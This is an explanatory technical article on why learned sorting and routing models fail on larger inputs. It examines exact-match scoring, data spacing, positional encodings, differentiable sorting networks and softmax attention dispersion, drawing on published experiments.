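# Why neural sorting and routing models fail on inputs larger than those they were trained on

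## How learned sorting and routing models are built and scored

Neural sorting and routing models are neural networks that learn, from examples or by trial and error, to put a list in order or plan a short route through a set of places. Conventional programs already sort lists of any length without mistakes, and conventional route planners are very good, so much of the interest in the learned versions is scientific. Researchers can generate as many practice problems as they like, at any size, and check the answers automatically. Learned routing could also be useful in practice by replacing some of the hand-tuning that route-planning software needs.

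The networks usually do well on problems of the size they were trained on, but often fail badly on larger ones. Length generalisation means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Routing researchers tend to call it size generalisation. The training length is the length of the longest list, or the largest number of points, in the training data.

### The two tasks

Sorting the list 42, 7, 19, 88, 23 gives 7, 19, 23, 42, 88. The same answer can be written as the rank of each number, in the original order: 4, 1, 2, 5, 3. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, and only one order is correct.

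The standard routing task is the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which asks for the shortest closed tour through a set of points. For the five points A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (4, 3), D (2, 5) and E (0, 3), the shortest tour is A–B–C–D–E–A, with length 15.7. The tour A–C–B–D–E–A has two legs that cross, and its length is 19.2. Five points allow 12 different tours and twenty points allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest tour quickly for every large set of points. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand at each customer and a limit on how much each vehicle can carry, so a solution is a set of round trips from the depot.

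Researchers score sorting and routing models differently because a list is either sorted or not, while a tour 1% longer than the shortest possible one is still useful.

### Three ways to produce an answer

Many sorting and routing networks are constructive solvers, which build an answer one item at a time and cannot take back an early choice. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026), the network receives a list of integers and a separator mark, then outputs the integers from smallest to largest. Each output is added to the input for the next step. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) uses the same approach to build tours. At each step, the network uses a summary of the whole map, along with the starting point and the latest point, to assign every point a probability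 of being the next stop. A mask sets the probability of visited points to zero, so the result is always a valid tour, whatever its length.

A network can also score each item and leave the ordering to an ordinary sorting routine. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2021) use this design for pictures of numbers in *Differentiable Sorting Networks for Scalable Sorting and Ranking Supervision*. Their network maps each picture separately to one scalar, and the ranking of those scalars is the answer.

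A third design for routing, the heatmap solver, scores every possible edge between two points in one pass. Five points have 10 possible edges and 1,000 points have 499,500. A separate procedure then picks edges that form a closed tour. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in their *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* that the single pass saves a great deal of computing time but may reduce solution quality, because it treats the edges as more or less independent.

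Many systems, whatever their design, finish with local search, a hand-written procedure that exchanges edges as long as this shortens the tour. The best-known exchange, 2-opt, removes two edges and reconnects the pieces the other way round. In the crossing tour above, a single 2-opt move replaces A–C and B–D with A–B and C–D, which gives the optimal tour. A good published result for a network plus local search may therefore be due in large part to the local search.

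Networks learn these tasks mainly through supervised or reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the network trains on solved examples, which are easy to generate for sorting but require a conventional solver for routing. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own tours and receives higher rewards for shorter ones, so it needs no solved examples.

### Attention and position

Most of the models at issue are transformers or borrow the transformer's central operation, softmax attention. Attention lets the representation of one item draw on all the others. From each item the network computes a key vector k and a value vector v, and from the item that is gathering information it computes a query vector q. Each of the three comes from multiplying the item's representation by a learned matrix. The weight on item i is

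αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / θ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / θ)

and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The dot product q·kᵢ measures how well item i matches the query. The exponential makes every weight positive, the division makes the weights sum to one, and the temperature θ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose that one item in ten matches better than the other nine by 5 points. At θ = 1 it receives 94% of the weight, and at θ = 2 only 58%.

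With the same lead and θ = 1, but 1,000 items instead of ten, the best match receives 13% of the weight. This spreading of weight as the number of items grows is called attention dispersion. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, under common conditions, training cannot prevent it.

The formula ignores the order in which the items arrive. Word order matters in language, so transformers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each item's place in the sequence. Sorting and routing do not strictly need one, since the answer does not depend on the input order. Kool and his co-authors leave it out for that reason, and so do Gatmiry and colleagues, who add that a network with absolute positions cannot be expected to work on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

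The reason is easiest to see in the simplest scheme, a table with one learned vector per position. A network trained on lists of at most sixteen items never adjusts the seventeenth entry. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) isolate the effect in a task much simpler than sorting, copying the token a fixed number of places before the end. They train a one-layer network on lengths from 8 to 16. With learned absolute positions, its accuracy is perfect up to length 16 and about 7% on longer inputs, where guessing would give 5%. With rotary encoding, which makes the match between two items depend on the distance between them, accuracy is still 83% at length 48. Stretching or rescaling the trained table of absolute positions does not fix the failure on longer inputs.

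Relative encoding does not guarantee that a model will work on longer inputs. A relative scheme with a fixed preference for nearby items copies the adjacent token well at length 48 but fails when the target is two places back. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also find that different tasks need different encodings. Learned absolute positions can work if training covers them. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, place their short examples throughout a long input window so that every entry in the position table gets some training.

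### Why a network runs on any length, and why that is not enough

The three matrices behind q, k and v have a fixed size, and the network applies them to each item in turn, so a longer list only adds terms to the sum. Zhou and colleagues point out that, ignoring positions, one setting of the weights defines a function on sequences of every length. If that function is a correct sorting method, it sorts lists of a thousand items as well as lists of ten.

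Training evaluates the function only at the training lengths, where many functions give the same outputs even though they differ on longer inputs. For example, a model could sort by outputting the smallest number larger than its previous output, which is right for any list. It could instead output a number slightly above the previous one that seems to be in the list. For ten numbers scattered between 1 and 500, this second rule may be right nearly always, so its training score would be almost the same as the first rule's. For four hundred numbers in that range, it may be wrong nearly always.

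Zhou's group conjectured that transformers tend to learn the general method when a short program in RASP-L, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, solves the task at all lengths. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, and their sorting networks did generalise strongly to lists of 50 items when the longest training lists had at least 35, though this is a modest increase in length. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained networks. They found that predictions that a task is hard were far more reliable than predictions that it is easy. A theorist can often write down weights that solve a task, but training is not guaranteed to find them.

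In both tasks, making inputs longer almost automatically changes their other statistics too. A difference in statistics between training and test data is called distribution shift. When 16 different integers are drawn at random from 1 to 512, the average value gap, the difference between neighbours in sorted order, is about 30. With 256 integers it is about 2, and with all 512 every gap is exactly 1. On a routing map of fixed area, nearest neighbours are roughly ten times closer together when there are a hundred times as many points.

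### Scores and the cost of a small error rate

Exact match (EM) is the share of test inputs whose whole output is correct. Element-wise accuracy (EW) is the share of individual items placed at the correct rank. If a network sorts the example list as 7, 19, 42, 23, 88, it scores 60% on EW and zero on EM. EW can also be low for a nearly sorted output. The output 19, 23, 42, 88, 7 only needs the 7 moved to the front, but every item has the wrong rank, so EW is zero.

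Routing papers mostly report the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour is longer than the best known one. The crossing tour above has a gap of 22.7%. On large maps, the best known tour comes from a strong conventional solver, often LKH-3, and need not be optimal. For comparison, Ba and colleagues report that always going to the nearest unvisited point gives a gap of 24.7% on random maps of 100 points, 25.0% on 1,000 and 23.9% on 10,000. The gap therefore need not grow with map size, but it can, even for a hand-written rule. Inserting points in random order, each where it lengthens the tour least, gives a gap that rises from 9.7% to 14.0% over the same range.

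Exact match behaves very differently. Suppose that an answer takes n steps, that each step is correct with probability p whatever happened at the others, and that no later step repairs an error. The probability that the first two steps are both correct is p × p, that of three is p × p × p, and for the whole answer

EM = pⁿ

| Number of steps n | EM at p = 0.99 | EM at p = 0.999 | p needed for EM of 90% |
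|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.9999 |

A network that is right 99% of the time at every step, at every length, would seem to collapse between 10 and 1,000 items, even though its accuracy per step had not changed. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for s = 50% and p = 0.99. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this version of the formula and stresses that a small gain in p allows a much longer run without mistakes. To compare networks trained on lists of different lengths, Petersen and colleagues also report EM5, exact match on lists of five.

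The measured share of fully correct outputs can be higher or lower than it would be if errors were independent. Petersen's best network for lists of 15 pictures ranks 83.7% of the items correctly. If errors were independent, about 7% of the lists would be entirely right, but the measured figure is 35.4%. Wrong ranks cannot occur singly, because an item in the wrong place displaces at least one other. The average list has 1.2 swaps of neighbouring items, and if these swaps were independent, about 29% of lists would be entirely right, which is much closer to the measured figure.

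Large language models show the opposite pattern on long repetitive tasks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had leading models of that year shift letters along the alphabet, add long numbers and multiply strings of quantum operators. The independent-error law fitted all 19 curves of accuracy against length badly, because accuracy stayed near perfect and then dropped faster than pⁿ. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also reject the law, based on different tasks, and propose one in which errors at different steps are correlated.

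If accuracy over n steps does not fit pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of a single step, the steps could be influencing each other, or p could be falling as inputs grow. Sinha and colleagues separated these two effects by editing a model's record of its own earlier answers while it kept a long running sum. Even when the record contained no mistakes, accuracy at the hundredth turn was lower than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more mistakes. Both effects were therefore present, though the inserted mistakes did not hurt models that reason at length before answering.

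### Four candidate causes

When a sorting or routing model collapses on larger inputs, four causes are worth separating, and each calls for its own check.

If exact match falls on larger inputs while the error rate per item hardly changes, the scoring rule may be responsible, provided the fall is about as fast as that error rate predicts. Reporting a partial-credit score alongside exact match makes this possible to check. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) does this by reporting the accuracy of individual item states as well as the share of fully sorted lists. For tours, the optimality gap already gives partial credit, so the scoring rule can explain much less of the drop in performance.

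If a network also fails on short inputs that have the statistics of long ones, data shift is the suspected cause of its failures on long inputs. Ten consecutive integers, for example, are spaced as tightly as the values in a very long list.

The architecture causes the failure if one of its components cannot work beyond the training length, regardless of what the network has learned. Examples are a position table whose entries past that length were never trained, and a softmax whose weights spread too thinly over longer inputs. Replacing only that component should change the input length at which performance collapses.

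The last possible cause is the training run. The network could have represented a general method but learned a different one. The starting weights alone can determine which method it learns. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer transformer on the same lists of sixteen numbers, in the same order, from different random starting weights. All the networks they compared sorted sixteen numbers perfectly, but only some sorted longer lists almost without error.

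## Sorting images of numbers

In the four-digit MNIST benchmark, a network must put pictures of numbers in order. Each picture shows a number from 0000 to 9999, made by placing four handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection side by side. Each training example gives n pictures and their correct order, but not the numbers they show.

Petersen and colleagues score each picture with a small convolutional network (a common type of network for images). The scores only need to put the pictures in the right order, so 0937 can get 0.2 and 4821 can get 1.7. At test time, an ordinary sorting routine ranks the scores.

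The network processes each image separately, so it can handle lists of any length, regardless of the length it was trained on. However, published experiments nearly always use the same list length for training and testing. When the lengths match, a network that scores badly on lists of 32 was also trained on lists of 32, so a difference in length cannot explain its lower score.

### Learning through a sorting procedure

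A network can't learn by gradient descent through an ordinary sort, because this kind of training needs an output that changes smoothly with the scores. If the score of one picture rises a little, the order usually stays the same, and when two scores cross, the order changes abruptly.

Petersen's group starts from a sorting network, which is a fixed schedule of comparisons rather than a neural network. Each comparison takes the values at two positions and puts the smaller one first. For a list of n values, the odd-even version has n layers, which alternate between comparing positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and comparing positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. The bitonic version repeatedly merges sorted runs into runs twice as long. It needs far fewer layers, 15 instead of 32 for a list of 32, and 55 instead of 1,024 for a list of 1,024.

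The next step is to replace each hard swap with a soft one. For values a and b in neighbouring positions,

α = σ(s·(b − a)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

soft minimum = α·a + (1 − α)·b

soft maximum = (1 − α)·a + α·b

If b is much larger than a, α is close to 1 and both values stay in place. If b is much smaller, α is close to 0 and they swap. In between, each output is a blend of the two. The steepness s controls how quickly α moves between 0 and 1 as the difference between a and b changes.

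Suppose three pictures A, B and C have scores 3, 1 and 2, and s = 2. The first layer compares 3 with 1. With α = 0.018, it outputs 1.04 and 2.96. The second layer compares 2.96 with 2 and outputs 2.12 and 2.84. The third compares 1.04 with 2.12 and outputs 1.15 and 2.01. The final list is 1.15, 2.01, 2.84, which is in the right order, although the values are no longer exactly 1, 2 and 3.

Training needs to know which picture went where, so the method also writes the blending weights of each layer into an n × n matrix and multiplies the matrices together. In the example, the product is:

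| | A (score 3) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Rank 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Rank 3 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Each column works like a probability distribution over the ranks of one picture. If the true order is B, C, A, the correct matrix has a 1 where this one has 0.88, 0.78 and 0.86, and zeros elsewhere. A cross-entropy loss measures the difference, and its gradient passes back through the swaps and the scores to the image network. This construction is still in use. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) describes software that includes a bitonic network of this kind, with a choice of smooth functions in place of σ.

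### Exact match falls but the network does not get worse

Petersen and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each list length. These are the results of the odd-even version on four-digit MNIST, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| n (training and test) | EM | EW | EM5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 93.8 | 86.3 |
| 7 | 75.4 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| 9 | 64.3 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
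| 15 | 35.4 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 32 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 86.7 |

Exact match drops from 95% to under 2%, while EM5, which uses lists of five for every network, hardly changes. EM5's standard deviation between runs is 0.5 to 1.1 points, so most of the differences in that column are noise. A network trained on lists of 32 is about as good at reading numbers as one trained on lists of three. Most of the drop in exact match therefore comes from the scoring rule, which counts a list as correct only if every item is in the right place. Three images have 6 possible orders, while 32 have about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The paper that introduces EM5 makes a similar point, that for large n exact matches become too rare to support any conclusion.

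EW falls too, from 96.7% to 69.1%, because values are closer together in longer lists. They always lie below 10,000, so the average gap is about 2,500 in a list of three and about 300 in a list of 32. A slightly wrong score that is harmless in the short list often swaps two neighbours in the long one. Networks that train on pairs put 98.1% of pairs in the right order. A list of 32 contains 496 pairs, so at the same error rate about nine of them would be in the wrong order. EW is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has got worse, unless the test lists stay the same length.

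EM5 does fall when a method learns less from longer lists. Fast Sort & Rank, an older method in the same comparison that computes soft ranks without a sorting network, has an EM5 of 73.5% after training on lists of three and 67.4% after training on lists of 15. Its exact match falls from 90.6% to 2.8%, and some of that fall is due to a worse neural network.

The same pattern holds on photographs. The Street View House Numbers data set (SVHN) contains house numbers of one to five digits from Google's street images, in many fonts and colours. Exact match for the odd-even version is 93.4% on pairs, 35.2% on lists of eight, 1.8% on lists of 16 and 0.0% on lists of 32. Its EM5 is 58.0% after training on pairs and between 62% and 64% after training on longer lists. The bitonic version trained on lists of 32 never gets a whole list right, yet its EM5 of 67.7% is the highest of any method at any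 training length. Choosing a network by exact match alone would therefore rule out the one with the highest EM5.

Petersen's group then trained the bitonic version on sets of up to 1,024 MNIST pictures, for 10,000 steps instead of up to a million. With four sets in every training step, EM5 rises from 71% for sets of 32 to 81% for sets of 1,024, but most of this gain comes from the extra pictures in each step. When every step uses 4,096 pictures, EM5 is 80.3% for sets of 32 and between 80.9% and 82.2% for larger sets, while runs with the same settings typically differ by 2 to 4 points. The group concludes that larger sets are better, but it is safer to conclude that they are no worse, which is still a good result for sets of a thousand pictures.

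### Ranking errors come in groups

If ranking errors were independent, exact match at n = 32 would be 0.691³², or about 0.0007%. The measured figure is 1.7%, more than two thousand times higher.

Counting swaps of neighbours works better, because an item at the wrong rank always displaces another. On average, a list has n(1 − EW) items at the wrong rank. Each swap misplaces two items, so the average number of swaps is m = n(1 − EW)/2. If the swaps occur independently, the chance that a list has none is e⁻ᵐ.

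| n | Measured EM | Independent items, pⁿ | Independent swaps, e⁻ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.2% | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 72.6% | 85.6% |
| 7 | 75.4% | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| 9 | 64.3% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| 15 | 35.4% | 6.9% | 29.4% |
| 32 | 1.7% | 0.0007% | 0.7% |

The swap model has no adjustable parameter and fits the short lists almost exactly. It also works on SVHN, where the predicted and measured figures for the bitonic version on lists of 16 are both 3.9%. On long MNIST lists the measured figure is somewhat higher than the prediction, probably because some mistakes are larger than a swap of neighbours. If the network reads the 1 in 1,203 as a 7, the image moves past about 19 others in a list of 32 and shifts each of them by one rank, so one misread digit causes about 20 wrong ranks. For a given EW, errors this large are concentrated in fewer lists, so more lists have no errors.

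Exact match on this benchmark falls about as fast as the partial-credit score implies, once the calculation accounts for one misplaced image displacing another. This makes a hidden fault that appears only on long lists unlikely, at least for this image network and lists of up to 32.

### The softening error

The blurring of values does get worse as n grows, because every soft swap pulls the two values towards each other. In the example above, the scores 3, 1 and 2 came out as 1.15, 2.01 and 2.84. Kim, Yoon and Cho (2023), in *Generalized Neural Sorting Networks with Error-Free Differentiable Swap Functions*, call the difference between the soft minimum and the true minimum the softening error. They prove that if the same pair went through the swap repeatedly, both values would converge to their average. In a numerical test with one common choice of σ, the values 0 and 4 were less than 0.001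 apart after nine swaps. No real sorting network repeats a single comparison like this, but an odd-even network for 32 items has 32 layers, and the blurring adds up across them.

A steeper σ reduces the blurring, but it is almost flat for values that are far apart, so the gradient vanishes and the network learns nothing from comparing them. Petersen and colleagues reduced both problems by transforming each difference x = b − a to x/|x|^λ before applying σ. With their usual λ of 0.25, a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.03 and a difference of 10 becomes 5.6, so small differences blur less and large ones still give a gradient. This raised the odd-even version's EW only from 94.5% to 94.9% on MNIST lists of four, but from 61.5% to 69.1% on lists of 32, as one would expect if these problems grow with the number of layers.

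Kim and colleagues remove the softening error altogether. Their error-free swap outputs

x′ = (min − soft minimum)* + soft minimum

and does the same for the maximum. The asterisk tells the training software to treat the bracket as a constant. When the network computes its output, the two soft terms cancel and x′ is the exact minimum. When the software computes gradients, the bracket drops out and only the smooth term remains. The price is that the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network has just computed. The authors also add a second loss, which compares the pictures in their predicted order with the pictures in the correct order.

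With the usual convolutional network, the error-free method helps only a little. In an ablation on lists of 32, it raises exact match from the soft swap's 1.4% to 2.1%, and EW from 67.9% to 69.2%. This gain depends on the weight of the second loss. Exact match is 2.1% with a weight of 0.1, but 0.7% with 0.01 and zero with 1. Softening explains almost none of the fall in exact match for this image network, although it is a real defect.

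The benefit is much larger with a different scoring network, a transformer without positional encoding that compares the pictures in a list before scoring them. On lists of 32, the larger of two such transformers reaches 32.1% exact match with soft swaps and 46.2% with the error-free method. The smaller one, which has fewer parameters than the convolutional network, reaches 16.3% and 37.8%. The two methods tie on lists of three, so the advantage grows with length. It is less clear why the transformer helps so much, since the value in one picture does not depend on the others. Kim's group presumes that attention lets the network learn relations between the pictures.

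Unlike in the original design, the score that a transformer of this kind gives a picture may depend on how many others are in the list, so its performance at one length no longer guarantees anything about its performance at another. Its errors also cluster more strongly. With the error-free method, the larger transformer places 88.9% of the items in lists of 32 correctly. The swap model would predict an exact match of 17% from that figure, but the measured value is 46.2%.

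### Newer methods and longer lists

*LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2025) computes soft ranks without swaps. Each soft rank is a sum of smooth steps, one for each score in the list, so no error can build up from layer to layer. Exact match on four-digit MNIST still falls from 93.1% at n = 3 to 31.6% at n = 15, and EW falls from 95.3% to 82.6%. Accuracy falls by almost the same amount in a sorting network, which supports the view that the chain of swaps is not the main cause.

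Accuracy figures are safer to compare within one table than across papers. For the deterministic version of NeuralSort, the 2019 method that introduced the benchmark, Petersen and colleagues list an exact match of 9.7% on lists of 15, which they copied from another group's paper. Struski and colleagues list 38.6% for the same version, which they took from the original publication.

Results on longer lists come from Zhang, Yang and Liao (2024), in *SymmetricDiffusers*. Their model learns to undo shuffles. In training, the pictures start in the correct order, the procedure shuffles them the way card players riffle a deck, and a transformer learns to reverse the shuffling. To sort a new list, the model starts from a random order and runs the reversal in a few large steps, three of them for a list of 100. The comparison includes both kinds of swap, again with the same n for training and testing.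 Each cell gives exact match, then EW, in per cent:

| Method | n = 32 | n = 52 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft swaps | 0.2 / 61.8 | 0.0 / 42.8 | 0.0 / 23.2 | 0.0 / 15.3 |
| Error-free swaps | 57.1 / 90.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 20.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Undoing shuffles | 55.1 / 88.3 | 27.4 / 82.1 | 4.5 / 69.3 | 0.1 / 52.2 |

The scoring rule explains much of the last row. At n = 200, the diffusion model gets one list in a thousand completely right, but it puts more than half of the images at the correct rank.

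Neither a change of length nor accumulated softening error can explain the middle row, because the networks had trained on lists of 52 and the error-free swap has no softening error. Between 32 and 52 pictures, the error-free method's EW drops from 90.1% to 24.2%. In the same comparison, Kendall's tau, a measure of pairwise agreement, drops from 0.879 to 0.170, so the share of pairs in the right order falls from 94% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. The error-free swap also does worse here than the soft swap. The most likely cause is therefore the training run. Hard swaps sort a list of any length when given correct scores, so the method could represent the answer, but the networks did not learn it. Zhang's group reports the drop but does not explain it.

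Each step of a shuffle becomes harder to reverse as the list grows. To address this, *Learning Permutation Distributions via Reflected Diffusion on Ranks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shuffles with gradual changes to continuous ranks.

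## Selection sort learned from lists of eight numbers

In the image experiments, each network was trained and tested on lists of the same length. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained transformers on lists of at most eight integers and tested them on lists of up to 100. Newer networks have sorted longer lists, but this study is an early, clear example of attention blurring as the input grows.

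### The plain transformer

Selection sort moves the smallest number in a list to the output, then repeats with the rest. Yan's group trained an ordinary transformer to imitate it on 20,000 lists of integers from 0 to 255. At each step, the network received the unsorted list and the part of the sorted list produced so far, and had to output the next number. It had no positional encoding, because adding one made the results worse, so untrained positional encodings cannot explain its failure on longer lists.

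The test set had 100 lists of each length, 60% of them with random integers. The rest had integers that were close together, because most errors came from confusing numbers such as 53 and 54. The plain transformer scored 93.11% on lists of eight and less than 10% on lists of 100.

These scores are element-wise accuracy (EW), not exact match, since a score of 93.11% on 100 lists is only possible if single numbers are counted. All-or-nothing scoring therefore cannot have caused the collapse, but EW exaggerates it because one missing number shifts every later number into the wrong position. Given the integers from 125 to 132 in mixed order, the plain transformer left out 131 and got everything else in the right order. That mistake lost two of the nine points (eight for the numbers and one for the end-of-list marker). Leaving out the 30th number in a list of 100 would lose about 70.

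The spacing of the numbers might also explain the failure on longer lists. Eight random integers below 256 are about 28 apart on average, and a hundred are about 2.5 apart, so long lists contain many close numbers. The group made the network better at telling close numbers apart, mainly by writing each integer in binary and changing how attention compares two items. The modified transformer scored 99.00% on lists of eight. Even if all its mistakes were on lists of close numbers, it got at least 97% of those numbers right. It still failed on longer lists, so close spacing alone does not explain the failure.

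The attention weights point to a different cause. For the first few outputs, the last layer of the network put nearly all its weight on one number in the list. After about eight outputs, the weight spread over many numbers, and the network often repeated the same number.

### Masking the numbers already used

The group's remedy, the Neural Execution Engine, keeps track of the used numbers outside the attention weights. It has a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per number, and attention ignores every number whose entry is 1. The network then repeats four steps:

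1. It reads the list through the current mask.
2. It outputs the smallest visible number, in binary.
3. It outputs a pointer to that number's position, which it takes from its last layer of attention.
4. A small convolutional network combines the old mask with the pointer to make a new mask, which hides the number just used.

With the list 42, 7, 19, 88, 23, the process runs like this:

| Pass | Mask | Output | Pointer |
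|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 7 | position 2 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 19 | position 3 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 23 | position 5 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 42 | position 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 0 1 | 88 | position 4 |

The input also contains an end mark, which the network learns to treat as larger than any number. On the sixth pass only the end mark is visible, so the network outputs it and stops.

The plain transformer has to work out from its partial output which numbers are still unused. The Neural Execution Engine does not see its earlier outputs and searches for a minimum from scratch on each pass. After training on lists of at most eight numbers, it scored 100% on selection sort at lengths 25, 50, 75 and 100. It also scored 100% at all four lengths on merge sort, which repeatedly combines two sorted lists into one.

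### How much of the algorithm came by hand

Yan and colleagues specified much of the procedure before training. They chose the algorithm, divided it into steps and gave the network the correct answer for each step. A fixed loop called the network again after every pass. The convolutional network could only process a position and its immediate neighbours, which suits algorithms whose mask changes near the pointer. The network had to learn to find the smallest of up to eight numbers, write it out and hide it.

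Even more of the merge sort procedure was designed by hand. The mask shows only one number from each of the two sorted lists, so the network never compares more than two numbers, however long the lists are. The perfect score shows that the pointers move correctly through long lists, but not that attention can pick one number out of 100. Selection sort tests this, because all 100 numbers are visible on the first pass.

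The Neural Execution Engine still uses softmax attention, so softmax did not make failure at length 100 unavoidable. According to the group, masking let the network learn much larger logits (the scores that go into the softmax), which keeps attention sharp. But the new design changed the mask, the pointer and the decoder's input together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Some of the two-layer networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained also narrow the search, using information gathered by the first layer instead of a hand-made mask.

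The training data also affected accuracy. The group reused the trained parts to build minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect all the nodes of a graph. Parts trained on sorting steps worked perfectly on random graphs of 100 nodes. When the group instead trained them on steps from the spanning tree algorithm and tested them on several kinds of graph, only 92% of the trees with 100 nodes were right. The group attributes the errors to the difference between the training and test data.

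### Why softmax weights must spread out

The proof by Veličković and colleagues that training cannot prevent this blurring on long enough inputs starts from the range of the logits. Suppose that all n logits lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and let δ = M − m be their spread. In the softmax formula for the weight αᵢ, with temperature θ, the numerator is at most exp(M/θ). The denominator is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m/θ), so it is at least n·exp(m/θ). Dividing one by the other gives

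αᵢ ≤ (1/n)·exp(δ/θ)

The same argument with m and M exchanged gives a lower bound of (1/n)·exp(−δ/θ). Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n if δ and θ stay fixed while the list grows, a result called the dispersion lemma.

To see what spreads occur in practice, the group fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The average δ over its attention heads was 5.69. Suppose that one item has a logit 5.69 higher than all the others, which is the sharpest attention this spread allows. Its weight is then 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−δ/θ)), and at θ = 1 this gives:

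| Items n | Weight on the best match | Upper bound from the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | no limit (above 100%) |
| 300 | 50% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 9% | 10% |

Because δ is in the exponent, every increase of 2.3 in δ allows a list ten times longer. In Gemma 2B, δ ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads. The best match falls to half of the weight at about 11 items when δ is 2.28 and at about 2.6 million items when δ is 14.78.

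The group's main theorem shows that a transformer cannot keep raising δ as its input grows if its tokens come from a finite vocabulary and its temperature is above zero. The finite set of token vectors lies in a compact (closed and bounded) region, which feedforward layers map to another compact region because they are continuous. A softmax layer outputs weighted averages of its value vectors, which stay within the region those vectors enclose. The logits therefore stay within fixed bounds however long the input is, so the lemma applies. For δ = 5.69, every weight is below 1% once the input has about 30,000 items. Integers below 256 are a finite vocabulary, so the theorem covers the plain transformer on selection sort, but not one with a mask that always leaves only two numbers visible.

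Veličković and colleagues prove that certain inputs, such as one large value among many copies of a smaller one, must cause errors once they are long enough. Their proof needs the weight on the large value to become too small for the computer to register, which takes about 2.5 billion items with δ = 5.69 and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Real networks fail on much shorter lists, and the theorem does not predict at what length.

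A head can also still lead to the right answer after its weights have dispersed. A list of 3,000 random integers below 256 contains each value about 12 times. If the logits of all 12 copies of the smallest value are 5.69 higher than the rest, each copy gets less than 5% of the weight, but together they get 54%. Because the copies carry the same information, the head's output is close to what it would be if a single item had 54% of the weight.

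### Adaptive temperature

One test of the theory used a task simpler than sorting. Each item in a set has a priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. A network with a single attention head, trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, handled sets of up to 16,384.

They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. Adaptive temperature computes the attention weights once and measures their entropy, which is zero when one item has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. A fitted formula turns the entropy into a lower temperature, and the network computes the weights again. For example, an entropy of 2 gives a temperature of 0.48. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over ten training runs:

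| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

The gains on larger sets are statistically significant but never exceed four points, and at 16,384 items both versions are close to the 10% expected from guessing. Adaptive temperature helped Gemma 2B more. The authors fine-tuned that model on written versions of thirty textbook algorithms, using adaptive temperature in both training and testing. Accuracy was higher on nearly all of the algorithms, but not on bubble sort or heapsort. The authors call the method ad hoc and note that the theorem still applies to it.

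A lower temperature helps only if the right item already has the highest logit. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested this by setting the temperature to zero in trained softmax networks, which gives all the weight to the item with the highest logit. This makes dispersion impossible, but the networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items.

A small bias in the learned logits caused the errors. The logits rose with priority, but each class also had its own fixed offset of a few thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16, neighbouring priorities are about 59 thousandths apart, so the offsets rarely matter and training does not remove them. In a set of 4,096, they are about 0.24 thousandths apart, and an offset can put an item ahead of many others with higher priorities. A calculation based on the offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half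 a point on average. Mohsenvand's softmax networks were less accurate than those of Veličković and colleagues, so they are better evidence for what causes the errors than for exactly how many occur.

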